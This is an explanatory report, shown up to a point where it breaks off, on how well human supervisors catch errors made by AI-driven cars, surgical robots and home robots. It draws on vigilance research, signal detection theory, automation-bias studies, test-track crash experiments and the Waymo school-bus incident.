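# Can Human Operators Catch Errors in Robots, Vehicles and Medical Machines Run by AI?

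## What operators are asked to catch

The supervisor, or operator, of an automated machine is a person who watches it sense and act by itself and corrects it when it goes wrong. Carmakers rely on human supervision for driver assistance, robotaxi companies for situations their software cannot resolve, and hospitals for surgical robots. A household that buys a robot takes on the same job, even if its members don't think of themselves as supervisors.

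Regulators also rely on human supervision. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and brake while the driver stays in charge. The regulation, as published on the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, states that these systems may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, but that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". How safe that assumption is depends a good deal on how the errors look to the person watching.

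*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, on a scene in which a car approaches a junction to turn left. The light for traffic going straight ahead is green and the left-turn arrow is yellow. The model's written output was a decision to accelerate through the junction because the straight-ahead light was green, even though that light did not apply to a car turning left. The best of the six paths it generated still strayed from the reference path by 8.83 metres on average. When the researchers replaced the written output with a sentence about the yellow arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop and the gap fell to 2.02 metres.

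### From camera to motion

Engineers have traditionally split automated driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera, radar and laser signals into a list of what is around the car. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns those into steering, throttle and braking.

In the left-turn scene, perception has to find both lights, read their colours and match each one to its lane. If it misses the arrow, prediction still forecasts the other traffic as usual, planning produces a smooth path for a car that has a green light, and control presses the accelerator. These three stages have worked correctly, but the car speeds into a junction where it should have stopped. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat this passing of errors from one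 stage to the next as a persistent weakness of the design.

In return, the design lets an engineer open the log and check whether the arrow was on the list. The list is an intermediate output, meaning anything a system shows between sensing and acting. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the main advantage of building cars this way is being able to pinpoint a faulty module. But developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly linked to planning, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, so a module can score well and still miss a light the car needed for planning.

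Many newer systems use one network trained to turn images directly into a path. They produce no intermediate list for an operator to check, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) describes such models as having no principled mechanism for inspecting their internal reasoning. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are neural networks that turn camera images and language into robot or vehicle motion. The reasoning versions produce a short text, called a reasoning trace, before they act, which gives operators some text to read.

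NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model in the left-turn case. The model takes in images from several cameras at several moments, plus a record of the car's recent movement. A vision-language model, the kind of network that answers questions about photographs, generates a trace that links a driving decision to its cause in the scene. A decoder then produces 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading, covering about six seconds of driving. NVIDIA reports that the whole process took 99 milliseconds in its road tests, less time than most people need to read one word.

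A person inspecting this kind of model sees a sentence and a path, and has to infer what the network detected. The sentence also may not accurately describe what determined the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's decoder draws on the vision-language model's stored internal state at every layer, and that state covers the images as well as the words.

Some companies build something in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own system, describes a model that is trained as one piece but still outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. Separate software checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo says in a later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that it uses this design because decisions in a pure image-to-steering network are hard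 to understand, and vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial detail.

Most of these outputs are for engineers to use, often after the event. The driver relies on the view through the windscreen, the car's motion and whatever the dashboard shows.

### Kinds of error

A system makes a perception error when it misses an object, misidentifies it or puts it in the wrong place. It makes a reasoning error when it perceives the scene correctly but draws a wrong prediction, plan or decision from it. Karnik and colleagues made much the same distinction when they labelled traces. They marked a trace as wrong if it contained a false statement about the world, or a correct description followed by the wrong action.

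One of their driving traces called for the car to nudge left around a stopped vehicle. No such vehicle existed, and there was a stop sign ahead. That is a perception error. For a reasoning error, imagine a car that correctly detects a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it, and drives past because the lane is clear. (Waymo uses a similar scene to explain why it added a vision-language model.)

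Surgical software makes a perception error if it labels the main bile duct as the smaller duct the surgeon means to cut. It makes a reasoning error if it labels both ducts correctly but proposes cutting before the clips are on. In one of Karnik and colleagues' kitchen simulations, a robot generated text stating that it was holding a coffee pot and would put it on the stove, although its gripper was empty. A robot that recognises both a plastic bowl and a hot burner, but still sets the bowl on the burner, has made a reasoning error instead.

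The left-turn case is harder to classify. The trace correctly includes the green light but omits the arrow. The network may have missed the arrow, which would be a perception error, or registered it and given weight to the wrong light, which would be a reasoning error. The driver sees the same acceleration either way, but the distinction matters for supervision because a person can check a claim about the scene by looking, whereas they need an independent view of what the machine should do next to catch a bad decision.

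A study of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, gives some evidence of which errors a robot's supervisor would meet. Karnik and colleagues sorted the model's claims into four types and had another AI model grade them. The claims were right 94.4% of the time about which object was which, 82.2% about where things were, 69.3% about whether the gripper was holding anything, and 68.8% about what to do next. These figures probably overstate everyday error, since the researchers built their data from scenes where the model's repeated answers contradicted one another. The differences between the types are more interesting than the exact rates, because a householder who saw the robot name every object correctly would have little reason to suspect that it was wrong about whether it was holding one.

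Errors also differ in whether the system reports them. A silent failure comes without any warning or request for help. The left turn is one example. Others are a surgical robot steering a needle by a scan taken before the tissue shifted, and a home robot leaving a mug half over the edge of the counter. In an announced failure, the system itself reports the difficulty through an alarm, a takeover request or a question. For example, a surgical robot may halt with a fault alarm, or a home robot may stop to ask which of two bottles is the detergent.

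An announcement gets the person's attention, but the person still has to make the judgement. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, reports that the car then sent a prompt to a human assistant in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and the investigation is still open.

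### Who watches, and with what in hand

For cars, the supervisor's duties depend on the level of automation, as defined in the standard from the engineering body SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes the levels in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching and stays fully responsible. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and the driver must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver.

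The move from Level 2 to Level 3 changes which failures the driver is expected to catch. A Level 2 driver must "constantly supervise", according to SAE's public chart (2021), and so must catch failures the car does not announce. A Level 3 driver mostly has to respond when the car asks them to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, calls this request a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise risk. An earlier text of the rule, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), requires little watching. The car must confirm that the driver is available, but signs such as blinking or a deliberate head movement within the last 30 seconds can count towards that. If the car is moving, the warning must include vibration within four seconds of the request. *Level 3 Automated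 Driving*, a paper from the US industry body Alliance for Automotive Innovation, allows for rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, in which the driver must take over without a request.

At Level 4 the driver's seat may be empty, and the remaining human is often a remote assistant who gives the vehicle information or advice. Companies testing such cars may also put a paid safety driver behind the wheel. This report has no equivalent levels for surgeons and householders, whose roles vary more from one machine to the next. The times below are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

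| Supervisor | What the person sees | What control the person has | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a partly automated car | The road, the car's motion, a dashboard display | Steering wheel and pedals | A few seconds, sometimes less |
| Paid safety driver | The same, sometimes with an engineering screen | Steering wheel and pedals | The same few seconds, at any point in a long shift |
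| Remote assistant | Camera images and the vehicle's question | An answer or a suggested route, usually no pedals | Seconds to minutes while the vehicle waits |
| Surgeon | A magnified view of the operating site | Hand controls, a pedal or a stop button | Under a second near a blood vessel, minutes when reviewing a plan |
| Householder | The robot, if in the same room; otherwise perhaps a phone app | A spoken command, an off switch, their own hands | A second for a falling cup, much longer for a stove left on |

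In the left turn, the driver has little time to catch the error. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second and needs about 19 metres to stop under firm braking at 5 metres per second squared. If the driver could first tell that something was wrong 50 metres from the stop line, because the car had not begun to slow, braking would have to start just over two seconds later. The driver could see the yellow arrow well before that point, but could not yet tell from the driver's seat whether the car was going to stop.

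### Four steps to a catch

Catching an error takes four steps. Some sign of the error must be visible to the supervisor. The supervisor must notice it, must understand that the machine is wrong and what to do about it, and must correct it in time. Each step depends on the ones before, so the chance of a catch is a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(catch) = P(visible) × P(noticed | visible) × P(understood | visible and noticed) × P(corrected in time | visible, noticed and understood)

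A good supervisor with good equipment might have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of the four steps. The chance of catching an error would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so about a third of errors would get through. Perfect noticing would raise the catch rate only to about 0.73, and reaching 0.9 overall would take roughly 0.974 at each step. One weak step lowers the catch rate by far more than improvements to the other steps can restore. If noticing drops to 0.3 and the other steps stay at 0.9, the chance of a catch is about 0.22.

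The formula counts only catches, so the rate of needless interventions has to be measured separately. A driver who braked at every junction would score well but endanger the traffic behind. The formula does help to locate a failure. In Austin the car was standing still and the right answer would have kept it there, so lack of time was not obviously the problem. Either the images did not show the signals clearly, or the assistant missed them, or the assistant misjudged what they meant. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

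Most experiments measure one or two of these steps. A study that sounds an alarm and times the driver's braking doesn't test whether the driver would have noticed the error unaided. Asking people to judge a clip they know may contain an error removes much of what makes noticing hard on an ordinary day, when long watching dulls attention and people check a reliable machine less. Researchers also can't simply multiply the best results for each step, because the probabilities have to describe the same people facing the same errors. Suppose signs of an error are visible in 90% of cases, and drivers notice 30% of those, understand 80% of what they notice and correct 95% of what they understand. They would catch only about one error in five.

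## Why people miss rare errors

Engineers usually automate a job because they expect a machine to do it more reliably than a person, but they often leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the operator's manual skill decays without practice, and that automation deprives the operator of the experience needed to handle unusual situations well. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, also quote her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention to something where very little happens.

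That last claim is about noticing. People fail to notice errors for at least four reasons, which are easy to lump together as inattention.

| Cause | What happens | Example at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection falls, or slows, as a period of watching goes on | A driver who would have caught the error ten minutes into the trip misses it after forty |
| Rarity of targets | People miss a larger share of errors when few outputs are wrong | A driver whose car misreads one light in a thousand takes an odd movement for normal driving |
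| Complacency | People check a system too little because it has been reliable | A driver stops looking at the lights because the car has handled every one this month |
| Automation bias | People accept a system's output over contrary evidence, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them | A driver sees the yellow arrow but assumes the car must have priority |

All four causes have the same result, a missed error, and more than one can affect the same driver. Researchers separate them by changing one thing at a time: how long people have been watching, how many outputs are wrong, how reliable the machine has been, or what the machine recommends.

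### Poor detection and reluctance to object

A supervisor may miss an error because they could not tell that anything was wrong, or because they suspected a problem but let it pass. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to vigilance since the early 1960s, distinguishes these causes using the hit rate H, the share of real errors that the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct outputs that the supervisor flags.

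The theory assumes that every output gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Errors give more evidence on average, but the amount varies for errors and correct outputs alike, and in the simplest version both follow a bell curve of the same width. The supervisor objects when the evidence passes a threshold, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations:

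d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A supervisor who flags 90% of errors and 5% of correct outputs therefore has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, which is 2.93 when calculated from the unrounded values. Suppose the hit rate falls to 70% an hour later. Two different changes could explain the drop.

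| | H | F | d′ | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| An hour later, less able to tell errors apart | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 1.64 |
| An hour later, more reluctant to object | 0.70 | 0.01 | 2.85 | 2.33 |

In both cases the supervisor now misses three errors in ten instead of one. If asked to speak up sooner, the supervisor whose sensitivity has dropped to 2.17 could catch 90% of errors again only by also flagging about 19% of correct outputs. A driver doing this would brake at about one in five of the car's sound decisions. The reluctant supervisor could catch 90% again while flagging only about 6% of correct outputs. The supervisor who has lost sensitivity needs rest, a better view or a clearer sign of the error, while feedback, different incentives or more frequent errors may make the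 other less reluctant.

Many studies report only the hit rate, which isn't enough to determine whether people have become less sensitive to errors or adopted a stricter threshold for reporting them. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) makes this criticism of vigilance research in general. Adding the false-alarm rate still leaves some doubt. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out that someone who looks away, dozes or daydreams for part of a watch will produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. That pattern is hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with some loss of sensitivity.

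### Time on watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the first major laboratory studies of the problem, prompted by wartime radar work. In the clock test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one each second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. The test lasted two hours, with a dozen double jumps in each half hour. People caught roughly 85% of them in the first half hour, roughly three-quarters in the second, and only slightly fewer after that.

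People who had stared at a pointer for two hours still caught most of the jumps, so Bainbridge's "impossible" was too strong. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in detection. Urging people to be especially attentive, much as carmakers tell drivers to stay alert, had no effect.

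Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what declines. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers become stricter about what they report, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a version of the clock task, found that sensitivity (d′) fell. Some early researchers tried to reconcile the results by proposing that slow-paced tasks mostly make people more reluctant to respond, while fast-paced ones also reduce sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged the sensitivity loss, partly because many studies had very few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes a related argument that much of the decline is a strategic shift driven by motivation and effort.

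Detection also declines in simulated automated driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly, and they rated the watching as demanding and stressful. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The experiment was small, with 22 participants and 15 hazards per drive, according to McWilliams and Ward's *Underload on the Road* (2021). That is about four hazards per person in each ten minutes if they came at an even rate.

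Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a larger follow-up experiment by the same team, with 60 licensed drivers. The drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from those that had stopped dangerously, intruding into the driver's lane. The researchers varied how quickly events came and how uncertain their location was. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, and drivers did worse when the monitoring was more demanding.

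The starting level is as important as the drop. Even in the first ten minutes, before time on watch had much chance to affect these drivers, accuracy reached about 88% at best. They missed about one in eight hazards even though they knew they were being tested, knew which hazard the car could not detect and had nothing else to do. Greenlee later told the Texas radio station KTTZ that drops across his studies ranged from 10 to 40 percent, depending on the task's difficulty, from a starting level of 80 or 90 percent.

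An easier task produces a much smaller decline. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 people, mostly young students, a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car. An oncoming vehicle passed about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 crossed the centre line. Participants had five seconds to respond to each of these hazards by pressing the space bar. They caught an average of 98.7% of the first 17 hazards, then 96.6%, 93.4% and 93.8% of the next three groups of 17. Response times rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

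Misses therefore rose nearly fivefold, from a very low base of about 1.3% to 6.2%. Sensitivity fell slightly and the threshold became stricter, so this experiment supports both sides of the old dispute. The researchers caution that hazards came almost twice as often in the practice session as in the drive, so participants may have begun by expecting too many and then adjusted.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but after more than 75 years of work, researchers still don't agree on why it happens. According to one group of theories, a dull task under-stimulates people until their minds wander. According to another, watching takes effort and uses up a limited mental resource.

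### Errors that almost never come

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they have only just started watching. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarer, people also gave up sooner on pictures in which they had found nothing.

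Signal detection theory explains why this might happen to a perfectly alert person. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, an ideal supervisor should object only when the evidence is more likely to come from an error than from a correct output by at least this factor:

[(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

If the two mistakes are equally bad and half the outputs are wrong, the factor is 1, and the supervisor with a d′ of 2.93 catches 93% of errors at the best threshold. If one output in a hundred is wrong, the factor is 99, and the same supervisor catches only 46% at the best threshold. The supervisor's eyesight and alertness are the same in both cases, but when nearly every output is fine, it makes sense to explain away a suspicious sign.

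On the road, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually causes some discomfort, so the ideal threshold should be far lower than that. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor returns to 1 and the best hit rate returns to 93%. But drivers experience the needless braking and irritated passengers that come with false alarms and almost never experience a crash, so everyday feedback pushes their threshold up.

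Klein and Feltmate reanalyse a 1960s experiment that fits this account. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as larger disks became more common, as they would with a more lenient threshold. Sensitivity did not change with time on task.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of the luggage misses were accidental presses by people who had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". Most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their answers. Wolfe's group replied with harder images, in which people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct their answers. The objection offers little reassurance about supervision anyway, because a driver who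 has let the car enter a junction cannot undo the mistake.

The effect also appears in expert work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the ordinary workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, they missed about 12%. Laboratory studies of supervision have to include many errors to get usable data, so they probably overestimate how well supervisors catch errors in practice.

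### Machines that are usually right

Besides misjudging what they look at because errors are rare, people may become complacent and not look at all. The best-known demonstration of complacency is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the system failed to correct a fault, and the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

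For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant. For the others, it switched every ten minutes between correcting 87.5% of faults and correcting about 56%. Participants with the constant system detected about 33% of its failures, while those with the variable system detected about 82%. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly all of the failures, even when reliability was constant.

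That second result shows that participants could see the failures. With three jobs to do, they had moved their attention away from the one that seemed under control. Complacency therefore depends partly on workload, which suggests that a driver holding a phone is more likely to miss a failure than one who is only bored. The numbers don't carry over directly to cars, because people wouldn't buy a car that failed one time in eight. A car that fails once in thousands of junctions gives drivers a much stronger reason to stop checking.

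Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If a gauge almost never goes wrong and other jobs need attention, the best strategy is to check it rarely, which means missing some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people checked less often than they should have, and few experiments calculate that ideal rate. The objection is mostly about blame, since operators who check optimally still miss errors. It implies that scolding operators is pointless when the job itself leads a sensible person to miss things.

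Automation bias can persist even when people have reliable evidence in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that monitored events and recommended actions. The researchers told participants that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, participants followed it in about 65% of cases.

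When a system fails silently, people are more likely to make the first of those errors, doing nothing because no alert came. The second is harder to fix with a better view because the participants already had the correct information in front of them.

More automation tends to make the problem worse. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Higher degrees improved routine performance and reduced workload, but they also made people worse at handling failures and less aware of the situation. The clearest harm came when a system went from analysing information to selecting or carrying out actions, as a car does when it steers and brakes by itself. A more automated car isn't necessarily more dangerous overall, since it may also fail less often.

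How noticeable an error is also affects whether people catch it. In the simulated drives reported in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), people responded quickly to conspicuous events on the road: a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead. They often failed to react when the automation failed while their own car was moving slowly. Such a failure may change very little in what the driver sees or feels.

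### How far driving resembles a laboratory watch

A driver on a real road has more to look at than someone watching a pointer on a blank dial in a laboratory. The scenery changes, other vehicles give clues about what will happen next, and dangers often build up gradually. The driver can also pull over. If these differences matter, decades of laboratory results may have little relevance to supervising a car.

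Cabrall and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested how closely driving tasks resemble classic vigilance tasks. They drew up a list of 18 features of the classic situation from the most cited vigilance research of each decade. In that situation, for example, a person watches alone for rare, brief and unpredictable signals among frequent, similar-looking non-signals, and gets no feedback on performance. They then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance for these features. Tasks in which people detected driving events and responded with driving actions had 36% of the features on average. Other tasks, such as pressing a button at a tone while driving, averaged 64%. No driving task had more than 67%.

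Those figures exaggerate the difference, because the publications often did not report whether a feature was present, especially for driving tasks. On average, 46% of features were unspecified for driving tasks, against 13% for the others, and the publications gave a signal rate for only 8 of the 39 driving tasks. Among the features they did report on, about two-thirds matched for driving tasks (36 of 54) and about three-quarters for the others (64 of 87).

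Most of those tasks also involved drivers who steered for themselves. Drivers who only supervise lose the activity that makes driving unlike a laboratory vigilance task. Cabrall and colleagues estimated that responding to a takeover request could share about 83% of the classic features of such a task, more than any other task in their review. Unlike a silent failure, however, a takeover request comes with an alarm.

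*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) gives some direct evidence from real cars. People drove four vehicles, including a Tesla, while doing a detection task. Performance on such tasks has declined faster over time on the road with the automation on than with the driver in control. These tasks measure general alertness, so they don't show whether the driver would have noticed the car choosing the wrong light.

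Of the differences between experiments and real use, the one that should most worry supervisors' employers is how often people need to step in. The centre-line hazards in Mishler and Chen's video appeared about every 40 seconds. McWilliams and Ward cite a 2019 analysis of a partly automated vehicle on the road, in which the driver had to interact with it only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 100 km/h. An experiment of 40 or 45 minutes can't reproduce those conditions, and the findings on rarity and complacency both suggest that people would do worse in them.

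### What helps people keep watching

Shorter shifts would do little to limit the vigilance decrement unless they were very short. McWilliams and Ward report that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off. Cutting a safety driver's shift from eight hours to four would therefore relieve fatigue but barely affect this decline. Frequent pauses look more promising. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like display while responding to lights. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. A company could rotate remote staff on such a schedule, but a family driving home on the motorway could not change drivers that often.

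**Active tasks** help if they don't compete with the watching. Mishler and Chen asked some participants eight recorded yes-or-no questions during the drive. One group heard general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another heard questions about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour. The general-knowledge group had an average hit rate of 98.0%, compared with 94.5% for both the driving-question group and the people who heard no questions.

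Surprisingly, questions about the road helped less than questions about the calendar. The researchers suggest that both kinds make people more alert, but looking for a speed-limit sign takes their eyes off oncoming traffic. The gain was 3.5 percentage points on an easy task, and the questions never coincided with a hazard, which can't be guaranteed in a real car. In other experiments, continuous tasks that put demands on memory have made vigilance worse, so these results don't justify letting drivers chat or read.

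Some of the best recent evidence on reducing the decline in vigilance is for feedback. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested 595 students on a nine-minute task in which letters appeared about once a second and the students had to respond only to a zero. After each of the first four blocks of 90 characters, everyone had a ten-second pause, during which half saw their accuracy for the block and half saw only a countdown. Sensitivity fell by about 0.17 per block without feedback and by about 0.03 with it.

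Both groups had the same rest, so the result counts against the idea that watching drains a resource that only rest can restore. But the task was short and one character in six was a target, and Robison and colleagues acknowledge several earlier studies in which feedback made no difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in practice, because telling a supervisor about a miss requires knowing the right answer, and a car that fails silently has not detected its own failure.

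**Inserted test errors** avoid this problem because whoever inserts the error knows the answer. Airports, for example, add fictional weapons to X-ray images and tell the screener afterwards. The method also makes targets less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that most of the remedies they tried failed, but short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback reduced misses in the periods that followed, when targets were rare. According to the theory above, the bursts lower the threshold, so they should also cause more false alarms.

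The number of test errors needed depends on how rare the real errors are. If one output in a thousand is wrong, raising the error rate that supervisors see to one in fifty takes about 19 test errors for every thousand real outputs. A remote assistant could receive practice questions at that rate, mixed in with genuine ones. Staging errors such as running a red light would be unsafe on a public road, so for drivers the method would have to stay in a simulator or on a display. Supervisors may also learn to treat anything strange as another test.

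**Attention monitoring** is meant to detect when the driver has stopped watching. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared seven systems on sale in about 2017. Most inferred attention from how the driver handled the steering wheel, and only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's system first displayed a written message to hold the wheel. It beeped about 15 seconds later, and at about 30 seconds it announced that automatic steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive and began to slow the car. At 100 km/h, the car would have travelled more than 800 metres by then.

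Cameras that watch the driver can detect more kinds of lapses than steering sensors can, and they can discourage drivers from looking at a phone. Drivers need to watch the road to catch most errors, but they can do so without thinking about what the car is doing. Someone daydreaming with their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel would pass both checks. Monitoring also doesn't directly help when drivers need strong evidence before they decide the car is wrong, or when they see the evidence but trust the car instead.

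**Training on failures** targets those last two problems. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) taught engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students met wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could be wrong. The first group checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, but they still didn't check everything they should have, and the experience did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. First-hand experience of failure seems to work better than a warning, which fits Mackworth's tests, where urging people to do better worked poorly. The experiment was too short to show how long the benefit would last through months of faultless operation.

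Researchers tend to recommend helping the supervisor do the job. Of the studies that Cabrall and colleagues surveyed in 2019, about 70% or more recommended supporting the person's mental processes or making better use of information from the surroundings. About half recommended training, selection or other ways of conditioning behaviour, and about half recommended reducing how much automation the person has to supervise. Fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether.

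## From noticing an error to stopping it in time

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to realize that the machine won't handle it, and then act in time. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, some drivers failed to do this and hit an obstacle they were looking at, several with their hands on the wheel. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 76 drivers from those experiments to time what each one did.

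### Crashes in full view

Each participant spent 30 minutes in a Volvo on a rural test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo appeared to steer and control its own speed, but a driver in the back seat was simulating the automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary, and had warned them that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 participants had classroom training on this. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder, and 30 participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

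After half an hour the car came over a crest, and a stationary object appeared 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds away. The object was a garbage bag for some drivers and an inflatable car for others. About three seconds later the lead car hid it again. When the lead car suddenly changed lanes, the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

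| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands not required on the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Garbage bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Middling trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, and only about half had started to steer by the time they hit the object.

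High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at almost the same moment, about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. The low-trust drivers then steered a median of 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers a median of 1.10 seconds. At 70 km/h, that difference is about 16 metres.

Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to a mistaken expectation that the car would act. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected this, although the researchers had told them otherwise, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. These answers and the drivers' trust ratings need some caution because drivers gave both after the event. Someone who has just done nothing and hit a bag has a reason to say they were relying on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association.

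Attention still mattered, as an earlier analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked relatively little at the road ahead during the preceding half hour. The track had no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, and an experimenter sat in the back, so 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road.

Requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer any earlier, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The result may also apply only to obstacles ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study of a car drifting out of its lane, in which drivers intervened more successfully with a system that required them to put their hands on the wheel if they ignored reminders to look up.

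### Failures that every driver caught

Drivers did far better in a simulator at the University of Leeds. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people two automated motorway drives of about 12 minutes each at 70 mph. The automation switched off without an alarm six times in each drive. When it did, the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, the car began to drift slightly, and a dashboard symbol changed.

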